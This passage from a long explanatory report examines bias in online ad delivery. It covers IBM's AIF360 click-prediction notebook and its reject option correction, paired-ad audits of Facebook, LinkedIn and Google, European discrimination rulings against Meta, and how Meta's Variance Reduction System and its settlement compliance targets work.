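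If the model gives each of 1,000 people a 2% chance of clicking, it predicts 20 clicks. If only 10 people click, the best q is 0.495, meaning the actual odds of a click were about half the predicted odds, and the score is 3.1. With 10,000 people, 200 predicted clicks and 100 actual clicks, q is the same but the score is 31. The score rises with both the size of the error and the size of the group, so one chance click in a tiny group does not dominate the results.

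The scan avoids testing every subgroup by working on one column at a time. It ranks the column's values by how far the predictions miss, and uses that ranking to narrow the combinations it tests to a few. It then does the same for the next column, and continues until the score stops rising. This is fast, but it can return a group that isn't the worst overall.

IBM sensibly says that data scientists can convert the score to a p-value by simulation, should run this kind of scan only on test data, and should treat the choice of which attributes to protect as a matter of policy, not statistics.

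### The notebook's click data

The notebook uses synthetic data that IBM supplied so users could practise on a simulated campaign. The data have 1,443,140 rows, one for each person who saw an ad, and include 2,374 clicks, a rate of 0.16%. That is at least 16 times the rate IBM reported for the real campaign, so the practice data are much easier to work with.

Each row also has the model's predicted probability of a click. The developers counted a score above about 0.365 as a predicted click, because this threshold gave 2,367 predicted clicks, nearly the same as the actual number. They then ran the scan, which found that the model overestimated clicks most for non-homeowners in urban or unknown areas whose income was above $100,000 or unknown. The model predicted 1,907 clicks from these 153,883 people, and 281 clicked.

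For simplicity, the developers continued with home ownership alone:

| Group | People | Actual clicks | Predicted clicks | Actual rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 1,268,486 | 2,042 | 423 | 0.161% | 0.033% |
| Non-homeowners | 174,654 | 332 | 1,944 | 0.190% | 1.113% |

The model predicted the total number of clicks almost exactly but assigned far too many of them to non-homeowners. They make up 12% of the people and account for 14% of the actual clicks but 82% of the predicted ones. The impact ratio, homeowners' click rate divided by non-homeowners' click rate, is 0.85 for actual clicks and 0.03 for predicted clicks.

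The developers departed from the playbook's advice in two ways. They scanned the whole dataset, so the test rows helped choose the group before the test began. They also gave the scan yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. When every p is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ln(q) × (actual clicks − predicted clicks). If predicted clicks exceed actual clicks, this score grows without limit as q falls towards zero, so it can't be converted to a meaningful p-value. The scan then effectively looks for the largest surplus of predicted clicks. The results fit this reading, since the surplus is 1,626 in the group it found and 1,612 among all non-homeowners.

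The scan still found a real problem in the practice data, where the model predicted 1,944 clicks from people who clicked 332 times. An advertiser who found the same pattern in a live campaign would have good reason to retrain the model.

### Reject option classification

The notebook uses reject option classification, a post-processing method that adjusts a model's predictions without retraining it. The method changes predictions only in a band around the decision threshold, where the model is least certain. Within that band, everyone in the "unprivileged" group gets the favourable prediction and everyone in the "privileged" group gets the unfavourable one.

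The software tries many combinations of threshold and band width on a validation set of 216,471 rows. Among those that meet a fairness limit, it picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of clickers and non-clickers that the model correctly identifies. In the notebook it chose a threshold of 0.01 and a margin of 0.0055 on either side, so the band runs from 0.0045 to 0.0155. A homeowner now counts as a predicted click with a score above 0.0045, while a non-homeowner needs a score above 0.0155, so the method amounts to a separate threshold for each group. The impact ratio on the validation data was 1.07, close to parity.

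That improvement is less impressive because the model was weak even before the correction. The best balanced accuracy the developers found without any fairness correction was 0.556. Predicting "no click" for everyone would score 0.5, despite being right 99.8% of the time. At 0.556, the share of clickers that the model flags is only 11 percentage points higher than the share of non-clickers it flags. The developers conclude that the correction caused virtually no loss of balanced accuracy, but the score was already close to 0.5. The threshold of 0.01 was also the lowest value they tried, and with an average click rate of 0.16%, the best threshold may be lower.

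The rise from 0.03 to 1.07 also combines the effects of adding the band and lowering the threshold from 0.365 to 0.01. Lowering a threshold can push the ratio towards 1 without any fairness method, because a threshold that everyone passes gives every group the same rate. The notebook's final comparison, on test data, isolates the band's effect by keeping the threshold at 0.01 with and without the band. There the statistical parity difference moved closer to 0 and the impact ratio closer to 1. The band did narrow the gap, but 0.03 is the wrong baseline for judging by how much.

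The method also didn't correct the error that the scan had found. The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* warns that the technique can't address bias in confident predictions outside the band. All 1,944 non-homeowners with predicted clicks had scores above 0.365, far above 0.0155, so they all still count as predicted clicks after the correction, and their group's predicted rate stays at 1.1% or higher. The correction reached parity by overestimating homeowners' clicks as well. If the rest of the data resemble the validation set, a ratio of 1.07 requires at least 15,000 homeowners with predicted clicks, compared with 423 before the correction and 2,042 who actually clicked.

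The fairness limit explains little of the result either. The developers required the statistical parity difference to stay within five percentage points. The original predictions differed by only 1.1 points between groups, so they would have passed despite an impact ratio of 0.03. A five-point limit might suit a hiring screen with a 40% pass rate, but it is almost meaningless when the model predicts clicks for around 1% of people.

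### Equal predictions and equal exposure

The notebook's developers labeled non-homeowners "privileged" because the model overestimated their clicks, and they note that they do not mean socioeconomic privilege. Someone who copied the code without that note could easily get the direction of the bias wrong.

Home ownership is also not a protected attribute under US discrimination law, but IBM treats it as a proxy. White households are more likely than Black households to own their homes. If an advertiser used the corrected predictions to decide who sees an ad, the lower threshold for homeowners would tend to shift the ad towards white viewers. A correction that looks fair by home ownership could therefore widen a racial gap that the advertiser had not measured. The playbook notes in general terms that mitigating one bias should not affect another attribute.

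The notebook can't show who would see the ad, because everyone in the data had already seen one. A zero in the click column means that the person saw the ad and did not click. Yet the developers conclude that the campaign targeted non-homeowners more, and in the playbook IBM describes the selection rate as the "rate of being exposed to advertising". The code calculates the share of viewers whose predicted click probability passes a threshold. Treating that share as exposure assumes that the advertiser shows the ad to everyone above the threshold and to nobody below it.

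In the vaccine campaign, the software instead used the predictions to choose which version of the ad each person saw, and everyone in the logs saw one. Changing a prediction from "no click" to "click" would not by itself have changed which version someone saw. According to the playbook, the team had only the winning version's score from the logs, so they could not tell whether another version would have suited a disadvantaged group better.

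Reject option classification, like other methods that set group thresholds, requires knowing each person's protected attribute. The playbook suggests that advertisers may have to infer such attributes from people's interests. When the inference is wrong, the software applies the wrong threshold to that person.

IBM presents the notebook as a learning exercise and warns that examples may not transfer even between two similar advertising products. The notebook does show how the functions fit together. But an advertiser who copied its code, as most participants in the study by Deng and colleagues did with tutorials, would get a fairness limit that is too loose for clicks and a threshold search that cannot go below 0.01.

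### What the signatories published

The playbook contains one result from a signatory, the agency Mindshare. Mindshare used a consumer-goods brand's sales data, in which women greatly outnumbered men, to build a model predicting who would buy. It compared this baseline with four versions corrected by reweighing, the reductions method or equalised-odds post-processing, alone or in combination.

Mindshare reports that the impact ratio between men and women "drastically improved by 6X", while accuracy stayed within about 1.8% of the baseline. It does not give the ratio before or after the correction, or say which corrected version produced the improvement. A sixfold increase could mean a rise from about 0.17 to 1, but it could also mean a rise from 0.05 to 0.30, which would still be far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

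The agency argues that the corrected model could identify male buyers the original missed and so increase sales. This is plausible, since a model trained mostly on women's purchases may overlook men who would buy. But the playbook has no figures for sales or ad delivery under the corrected model. Adam Gerhart, Mindshare's chief executive, told AdExchanger that the agency had begun using the toolkit for clients and did the analysis after campaigns ended.

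Bob Lord, the IBM executive who led the initiative, told VentureBeat at the time that IBM was analysing past campaigns for a few quick-service companies and that he hoped it could build the technology in from the start within a year. In August 2023 IBM agreed to sell The Weather Company, including its advertising technology business, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. AIF360 did not depend on that business, because its code had been a Linux Foundation project since 2020.

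Delta, one of the first large companies to sign, said it expected to learn more about how bias affects marketing campaigns. Emmakate Young, who ran its brand marketing, said in IBM's announcement that the effort would extend inclusive representation from the content of Delta's ads to their delivery. On large social platforms, however, delivery depends on the platform's auction, which Delta cannot inspect or correct.

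## Why do neutral ads reach unequal audiences?

An employer can ask a platform to show a job ad to both men and women and still find that most of the people who saw it were men. This is delivery skew, a demographic difference between the people who see an ad and the people who could have seen it. Some unequal audiences result from the advertiser's targeting. Since 2013, researchers have tried to measure how much of the inequality arises afterwards, in the auctions the platform runs whenever a user opens a page.

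### How an auction skews an audience

Meta ranks the ads competing for a user by their "total value". Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score rates the ad's text and images.

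Suppose an employer bids $2 per click on an ad for a driving job, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the target audience each open the app once. If Meta predicts a 2% chance that each person will click, the ad is worth $2 × 0.02, or 4 cents, ignoring the quality score. If the best rival ad in each auction is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 cents, the employer wins 40% of the auctions and reaches 400 men and 400 women. The table below keeps the men's auctions the same and changes one thing at a time for the women.

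| What differs for women | Ad's value | Best rival | Women reached | Women's share of audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 cents | 0–10 cents | 400 | 50% |
| Meta predicts a 1% click rate, though the true rate is 2% | 2 cents | 0–10 cents | 200 | 33% |
| Rival advertisers pay more to reach women | 4 cents | 0–16 cents | 250 | 38% |
| Women really do click less, at 1.5% | 3 cents | 0–10 cents | 300 | 43% |

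*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists these three causes as predicted relevance, competition and baseline engagement rates. Their effects can add up. If Meta predicted 1% for women and rivals paid up to 16 cents, the ad would reach 125 women and 400 men. An employer could not tell from the final audience which cause was responsible.

### The price of women's attention

Competition was the first cause researchers documented in job advertising. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2016) field-tested an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it. Other advertisers had driven up the price of reaching younger women, a prized audience, so an algorithm that favoured cheap views showed the ad to more men. The Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business-school centre, describes the expensive group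 as women aged 25 to 34. The pattern also appeared on other major digital platforms. Women clicked on the ad more often than men did, so lack of interest doesn't explain the gap.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the competition theory directly in *Discrimination through optimization* by running the same Facebook ad, targeting the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The cheapest campaigns reached an audience that was over 55% men, while the most expensive tilted towards women, reaching an audience that was under 45% men. A small employer and a large one could therefore run identical ads and reach different people.

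### Running two ads at once

Competition between advertisers makes it harder to attribute unequal audiences to a platform's algorithm. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names given mainly to Black babies were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record. A later experiment found that Google accounts set to female saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs. Neither study could separate the effect of the platform's predictions from the effects of rival bids and users' behaviour.

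Ali and colleagues used paired ads to isolate the effect of an ad's content on who sees it. The auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, but with different content. If fewer women are online that day, or if women cost more to reach, both ads are affected equally. The auditor then compares the two audiences with each other instead of with an even gender split. If both ads reach 60% men, the test gives no evidence of bias in how the platform handles their content.

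The test for a real difference divides the gap between the two shares by its expected sampling error:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the women's shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers, and s is the women's share of both audiences combined. If each ad has 1,500 viewers, and women make up 52% of one audience and 44% of the other, Z is 4.4, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96.

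Race is harder to measure because Facebook tells advertisers which regions viewers are in but not their race. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. When Facebook reported a view in Raleigh, they could infer the viewer's probable race. They also ran each housing ad on a second audience with the regions swapped, so that they would not mistake differences in local tastes for racial ones.

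Researchers spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. An ad for bodybuilding went to an audience that was over 75% men, and one for cosmetics to an audience that was over 90% women. The picture affected the gender balance far more than the headline or text did. When the researchers swapped the pictures of two ads that were already running, the gender balance reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

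A further experiment showed that the skew did not depend on how people reacted to the picture. The researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so users saw a white square but the image data stayed in the file. The ads targeted all US users, yet those with stereotypically male images still reached audiences that were about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with stereotypically female images. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images automatically and using the results to decide who saw the ads.

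The job ads showed the largest differences. The researchers advertised eleven kinds of work, each with five different pictures, and targeted the same audience every time. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white. Ads for janitors reached an audience over 65% female and over 75% Black, and supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% female. Some housing ads reached audiences over 72% Black, about the same as a neutral ad for Google, while others reached audiences as little as 51% Black.

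### Jobs that need the same qualifications

A platform could answer that lumber work and supermarket work call for different skills. US employment law lets an advertiser prefer people with genuine qualifications for a job, so a skew that only tracked qualifications might be lawful. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore paired vacancies with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differ by sex:

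| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% men) | Instacart (over 50% women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (14–19% women) | Netflix (35% women in technical jobs) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women in jewellery shops) |

The workforce data are rough, and the Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, but they are needed only to show the likely direction of a stereotype. The ads used logos or pictures of offices, with no people.

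In February 2021, the researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a new audience each time. Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed toward the stereotype in all nine runs. LinkedIn's was significantly skewed in only one run, and that skew went against the stereotype.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because the audit could have missed a modest skew. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location, and LinkedIn withheld location for 31% to 44% of the impressions they examined in detail. That left about 450 usable impressions per driver ad in one run. Women accounted for 49% of the impressions for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. With samples that small, only a gap of about 6.5 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant. The audit does rule out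 skew on Facebook's scale in those runs.

These runs used the conversion objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to apply. The researchers repeated the Facebook tests with the reach objective, under which it tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each kind of job still showed significant skew. An employer's choice of objective therefore worsened the skew but was not its only source.

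### When seeing more ads is the harm

The group that sees an ad for a driving job less often loses out, but with some products the group that sees the ad more often does. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) looks at for-profit colleges, whose students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones.

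The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that admitted most applicants and offered online degrees. Between April 2023 and April 2024, they ran matched ads on Meta to audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. With neutral pictures, the for-profit ad reached a higher share of Black users in all six runs, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The gap widened when the ads used pictures from the colleges' own campaigns, which more often showed Black students at the for-profit colleges and white students at the public ones. For Strayer University and Colorado State, it rose from 7 to 11 percentage points.

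They then tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Each ad's audience had a higher proportion of Black users than the audience for the matching public college's ad, and two of the gaps were statistically significant. In one run, DeVry University's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's.

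The researchers acknowledge that brand familiarity could explain some of this, since a Black user may be more likely to know a college that many Black students attend. They tried to limit this effect by choosing colleges without elite status and advertising in a state where none of the colleges had ties. A toolkit user who entered "saw the ad" as the favourable outcome would have concluded that Meta was treating Black users well.

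### Auditing without race data

Only a few US states publish voter files that record race, so auditors elsewhere have to guess it. A common method estimates race from surname and address but misclassifies many people. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) shows that these errors hide skew in who sees an ad.

Suppose an auditor builds an audience of 10,000 people labelled Black and 10,000 labelled white, and 80% of the labels in each group are right. The platform shows an ad to 6% of the Black users and 4% of the white users, so 60% of the people who see it are Black. But the ad reaches 560 of the people labelled Black (6% of 8,000 plus 4% of 2,000) and 440 of those labelled white, so the auditor records that 56% are Black. If a second ad has the opposite pattern, the true gap between the two ads is 20 points, but the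 auditor measures only 12.

Labelling errors can hide a smaller gap completely. With 1,000 viewers per ad, the one-sided test used in the education audit would detect a true gap of 5 points. If the race labels were only 80% accurate, the measured gap would shrink to 3 points and the test would miss it. Imana and colleagues correct for this by estimating the error rates on people whose race is known and applying them to the people who see the ad. In simulations, the correction recovered skew that went undetected in the uncorrected data. They used simulations because nobody outside a platform can set its true skew to a known level, so the method still needs testing on live campaigns.

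### What happened when Facebook removed sex and age

If a platform's predictions cause unequal audiences, one possible remedy is to remove sex and age from their inputs. Facebook tried this with Lookalike Audiences, a targeting tool that takes a list of people, such as an employer's current staff, and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2019, to settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook agreed to a modified version for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences, that would ignore age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and ZIP code.

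Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, built lists of voters with known characteristics and fed each list to both tools. When the list contained only women, the ordinary tool delivered an ad to an audience that was 96.1% women, and the modified tool to one that was 91.2% women. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men. The results for age were similar.

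To measure racial makeup, the researchers counted how many voters from large North Carolina lists were in each new audience. When the modified tool started from Black voters, the audience included 62% of the Black list and 12% of the white list. When it started from white voters, the audience included 36% of the white list and 10% of the Black list. The same pattern appeared in twenty repeats with fresh samples, though it was slightly weaker than with the ordinary tool. Most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race remains unknown.

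The researchers then imitated an employer looking for people like its own staff. They generated every possible two-to-five-letter address ending in @fb.com, and Facebook matched these to about 11,000 accounts, presumably its employees'. When they showed a generic job ad to a Special Ad audience built from these accounts, 88% of the viewers were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random users. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of viewers, compared with 15% for the random-user audience.

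Online behaviour acted as a proxy for the deleted fields, much as other features did in Criteo's job-ad data, though Sapiezynski and colleagues don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. Ad delivery added further skew. When the researchers targeted ads for two kinds of work at the same audience, built from random users, 66% of the people who saw the artificial intelligence job ads were men, while 72% of those who saw the supermarket job ads were women.

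### Audits and rulings since 2025

The most important recent decisions come from Europe. *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes a case that began when the campaign group Global Witness ran paid Facebook ads for real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. After about a week, ads for mechanics and electricians had gone mainly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. Repeats in the Netherlands and France gave similar results.

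The campaigners complained to regulators in both countries. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta Ireland's ad algorithm had a discriminatory effect based on sex and that the company had failed in its duty of care to Dutch users. It did not find age discrimination, though the campaigners had seen some age groups get more of the ads than others. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In late 2025 the French equality watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, also found unlawful discrimination and gave Meta three months to fix it.

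Much of the detail comes from Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation that pursued the case. Bannor says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which ad. Facebook had by then blocked advertisers in the EU from targeting job ads by age or gender, so employers could not use information that the platform was using to choose who saw their ads.

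The audits by Ali and colleagues helped prompt a US Justice Department lawsuit. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta began adjusting the delivery of housing ads, and it later did the same for job and credit ads. The adjustment did not cover the college ads, so the 2024 audit could still measure Meta's unadjusted delivery.

Skew also occurs outside social media. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that used Google Search ads to promote tax advice, grants and other help for small businesses. Women own 39% of US businesses, and the agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, Google consistently delivered the ads more to users it had labelled male. The study used records from a real campaign and had no paired ads, so it shows the skew but doesn't isolate its cause.

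### Does the skew reflect what people want?

Platforms can make a serious case that unequal delivery reflects users' interests. Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums to the same audience. The users reached were 45% white for the general list, 80% for the country list and 13% for the hip-hop list. The researchers acknowledge that the system could be working as intended, because people would rather see ads for music they like. Corpus and Koenecke note, from earlier research, that if groups truly engage at different rates, enforcing equal delivery makes the system less effective even when its predictions are perfect.

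The paired job ads don't rule out the defence that delivery follows users' interests. The jobs in each pair require similar qualifications, but women may on average be more interested in shopping for groceries than in delivering pizza. The transparent pictures show that Facebook predicted interest before anyone reacted, but those predictions could still have been right on average. The science-careers ad is the clearest counterexample, because fewer women than men saw it even though women were more likely to click on it.

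For jobs, housing and credit, an average difference in interest doesn't justify withholding the ad. In the last row of the auction table, Meta's predictions are accurate, and 98% of men and 98.5% of women ignore the ad. Yet the ad reaches a quarter fewer women, because the half-point difference in click rates changes which ads win the auction. A woman who would have applied can miss the ad because other women clicked less. The platform also learns from clicks, and it gets none from people who never see the ad.

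A family that doesn't see an ad for a flat, or a borrower who doesn't see one for a cheaper loan, may be worse off for years, while a listener who misses an ad for a country album loses very little. US law singled out these markets before online auctions existed, but how far it applies to the platforms is unsettled. Imana and colleagues note in the job-ad audit that Title VII may not cover platforms, and that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what others publish, may protect a platform that only carries out the objective an advertiser chose. That protection looks weaker when the skew comes entirely from the platform's own algorithm.

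### What an advertiser can see and change

Toolkits need a record for each person, but an advertiser on Meta receives only totals. The advertiser can't calculate even the simplest metric, the impact ratio, because Meta doesn't report how many eligible men and women were online and did not see the ad. If an ad reached 600 men and 400 women, the advertiser can't tell whether the auction favoured men or more men were using the app that day.

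Other platforms' audience data has different gaps. In 2021, LinkedIn's reports covered viewers' location, job title, industry and company but not their age or gender. Google labels users male, female or unknown, and Corpus and Koenecke warn that the unknown group may include more poor and non-binary people. Buying the missing data is a bad option because earlier research they cite found data brokers' demographic labels less accurate than a coin flip.

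Advertisers are even less able to use the mitigation algorithms, which need the platform's training records, control of its training, or each user's score and group during the auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues note that Meta's machine learning controls the bid, the estimated action rate and the quality score, and that advertisers see none of them. IBM's advertising toolkit uses logs of people who have already seen an ad, so it too starts after the skew has arisen.

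Advertisers have some influence over who sees their ads. They can use pictures without people, choose the reach objective, raise the budget or, where the platform allows it, divide the budget between separate campaigns for each group. But they largely don't know how these choices affect the racial makeup of the audience. To find out, an employer would have to run its own paired-ad audit, and the 2021 audit took months of work and cost close to $5,000.

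## Did Meta's correction of ad delivery reduce discrimination?

Meta, unlike its advertisers, can inspect and correct the auctions that choose who sees an ad. In January 2023, under a settlement with the US Justice Department, it began adjusting the delivery of housing ads in the United States, and it later did the same for job and credit ads. Outside researchers have since tested the adjustment on live ads. When they declared an ad as housing, the racial mix of its audience moved much closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. These ads also reached fewer people for the same money. The adjustment had little effect on ads declared as employment or credit.

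### The settlement

In August 2018 an official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint alleging that Facebook's targeting options and ad delivery broke the Fair Housing Act. HUD issued a formal charge in March 2019, and Facebook chose to have a federal court decide it. The government held off suing while the two sides negotiated. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, formerly Facebook, and filed a settlement the same day. The department's press release, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, describes the lawsuit as its first over algorithmic discrimination under the Act.

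On 27 June, a federal judge in New York approved the terms of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). Meta denied all wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time, and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. Meta had modified that tool to ignore age and gender, but Sapiezynski and colleagues had shown that its audiences were still heavily skewed.

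Meta also promised to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids so that the people who see a housing ad more closely resemble those who could have seen it. Meta and the government had until December 2022 to agree on how well VRS had to work, or the settlement would lapse and the government could resume its case. They agreed after a short extension, and VRS had to be in operation by 9 January 2023. The settlement would then run until 27 June 2026.

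### How VRS measures a gap

Imana and colleagues, in their 2025 evaluation of VRS, set out the settlement's definitions as formulas. For each ad, Meta takes four steps:

1. It identifies the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.
2. It calculates each group's **eligible ratio**, the group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.
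3. Once the ad is running, it calculates each group's **delivery ratio**, the group's share of that ad's impressions.
4. It calculates the **variance**, which is half the sum, over groups, of the absolute differences between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each make up 0.5 of an ad's eligible audience, but men get 0.4 of its impressions and women get 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, Meta compares four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

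Heavy users count for more in this calculation. If an audience has 1,000 men who each saw 600 ads in the past month and 1,000 women who each saw 900, women's eligible ratio is 0.6, even though they are half the audience. This weighting makes practical sense because Meta can't show many ads to someone who rarely opens the app. But past impressions also reflect Meta's earlier delivery decisions. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the US non-profit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a fairness target should not depend on earlier ad delivery.

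The settlement uses two variance limits, 10% and 5%. The 10% limit permits a disparity that would fail the four-fifths rule for hiring. In the example above, men received 0.8 times their eligible share and women 1.2 times theirs, an impact ratio of 0.67. A 5% variance would give a ratio of 0.82. The limits allow even more skew against a small group. If Black users had an eligible ratio of 0.12 and received 0.02 of the impressions, with the rest going to white users, the variance would still be 10%.

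Meta doesn't record its users' race. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code, and assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. Errors in these estimates tend to hide skew, as they do for outside auditors, so the real racial gaps are probably somewhat larger than measured.

Meta also adds random noise to the counts by race so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's estimated race, a technique called differential privacy. Imana and colleagues question the need for it, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate. They also say the noise makes Meta's numbers harder to check, since Meta could attribute any discrepancy to it.

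### How VRS changes the bids

In Meta's total-value formula, VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid by another factor, the VRS multiplier. A multiplier above 1 makes the ad more likely to win the auction for a particular user, and one below 1 makes it less likely.

A machine-learning model, trained on past data, decides whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to reduce the variance. It receives the ad's latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person who might see the ad, but not that person's recorded gender or estimated race. Other information about users therefore acts as a proxy for their race and gender, as it does when a platform's predictions cause the skew, but here the proxies help to correct it. Among the toolkits' categories, VRS is closest to post-processing, because Meta leaves its click predictions alone and changes how it uses them.

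The result depends on which bids Meta changes. Take the earlier auction in which the advertiser bids $2 per click and Meta wrongly predicts that women will click half as often as men. If the advertiser is now a landlord, the ad reaches 400 men and 200 women. Three different corrections would remove the gap:

| Multiplier for men | Multiplier for women | Men reached | Women reached | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
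| 1 (no change) | 1 (no change) | 400 | 200 | 17% |
| 1 | 2 | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 300 | 300 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0% |

Doubling the bids for women reaches the most people but costs the landlord the most. Halving the bids for men is levelling down, because 200 men lose the ad and no woman gains it. Meta would get the same credit for all three under the settlement, which doesn't require the total number of impressions to stay the same. Imana and colleagues recommend that future agreements explicitly guard against this.

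### What Meta had to achieve

The compliance targets set the coverage Meta must reach, which is the share of housing ads whose variance is within a limit. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets that rose in three stages during the first year. The table gives the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which made up the vast majority of housing ads on Meta, and the results for May to August 2024.

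| Ads with a variance of | Target for April 2023 | Target for December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less by sex | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% or less by sex | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% or less by race or ethnicity | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% or less by race or ethnicity | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, but one in seven of these housing ads had a racial variance above 10%, and almost a third had one above 5%. The letter has no figures from before VRS, so beating the targets doesn't show how much the system improved delivery.

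The 2024 results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met the targets in the first reporting period, January to April 2023, and in each of the next four.

Every four months Meta gave Guidehouse a dataset that listed, for each housing ad, the impressions that each group in the eligible audience had received, the impressions of the ad that each group received, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse redid the arithmetic and got exactly the same coverage. This confirms that Meta calculated correctly from its own totals, but not that the totals were right.

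Guidehouse did not have records of individual users, so it tested Meta's method on a synthetic dataset of housing ads over ten days. The results changed with the 50% cut-off for estimating race and could change with the noise added for privacy, but Guidehouse judged both choices reasonable. It also found that Meta had sometimes sampled too few users when estimating the eligible audience. With 385 users or fewer, the margin of error is at least five percentage points, the size of the stricter variance limit. Guidehouse calculated that Meta would still have met its targets after correcting for any inflation of coverage from these small samples.

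Imana and colleagues argue that the reviewer, Guidehouse, needed more access. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on what advertisers paid. Imana and colleagues also write that Meta did not share the settings for its privacy noise with Guidehouse, although Guidehouse reports that the compliance agreement defines them. The settlement let Guidehouse request more data, and let the court settle a dispute, but only if the data were necessary to verify the agreed metrics, which did not include the number of people who saw an ad.

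Meta's public account also relies on the agreed metrics. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta reports that the reviewer had verified its compliance, calls this "another step to help advance fairness and equity in our ads system" and announces plans to extend VRS to employment and credit ads.

### Gaps in the terms

The settlement's measure counts showing an ad to one person many times the same as showing it once to many people. In an extreme example from Imana and colleagues, an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero. But if the ad is for a flat to rent, the women who never saw it have missed the same opportunity as if it had been shown only to men. Both Ebadolahi and Imana's team recommend instead measuring reach, the number of different people who saw the ad.

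The coverage targets also count every ad equally, so an ad with 1,000 impressions matters as much as one with a million. The 81% target for race let Meta leave 19% of ads outside the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues examined how much this could matter using about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. Together, the ads had 1.3 billion impressions. If the exempt 19% were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with 19% if Meta picked them at random. The 61% target for the stricter limit would let Meta exempt the largest 39% of ads, which account for 90.3% of impressions.

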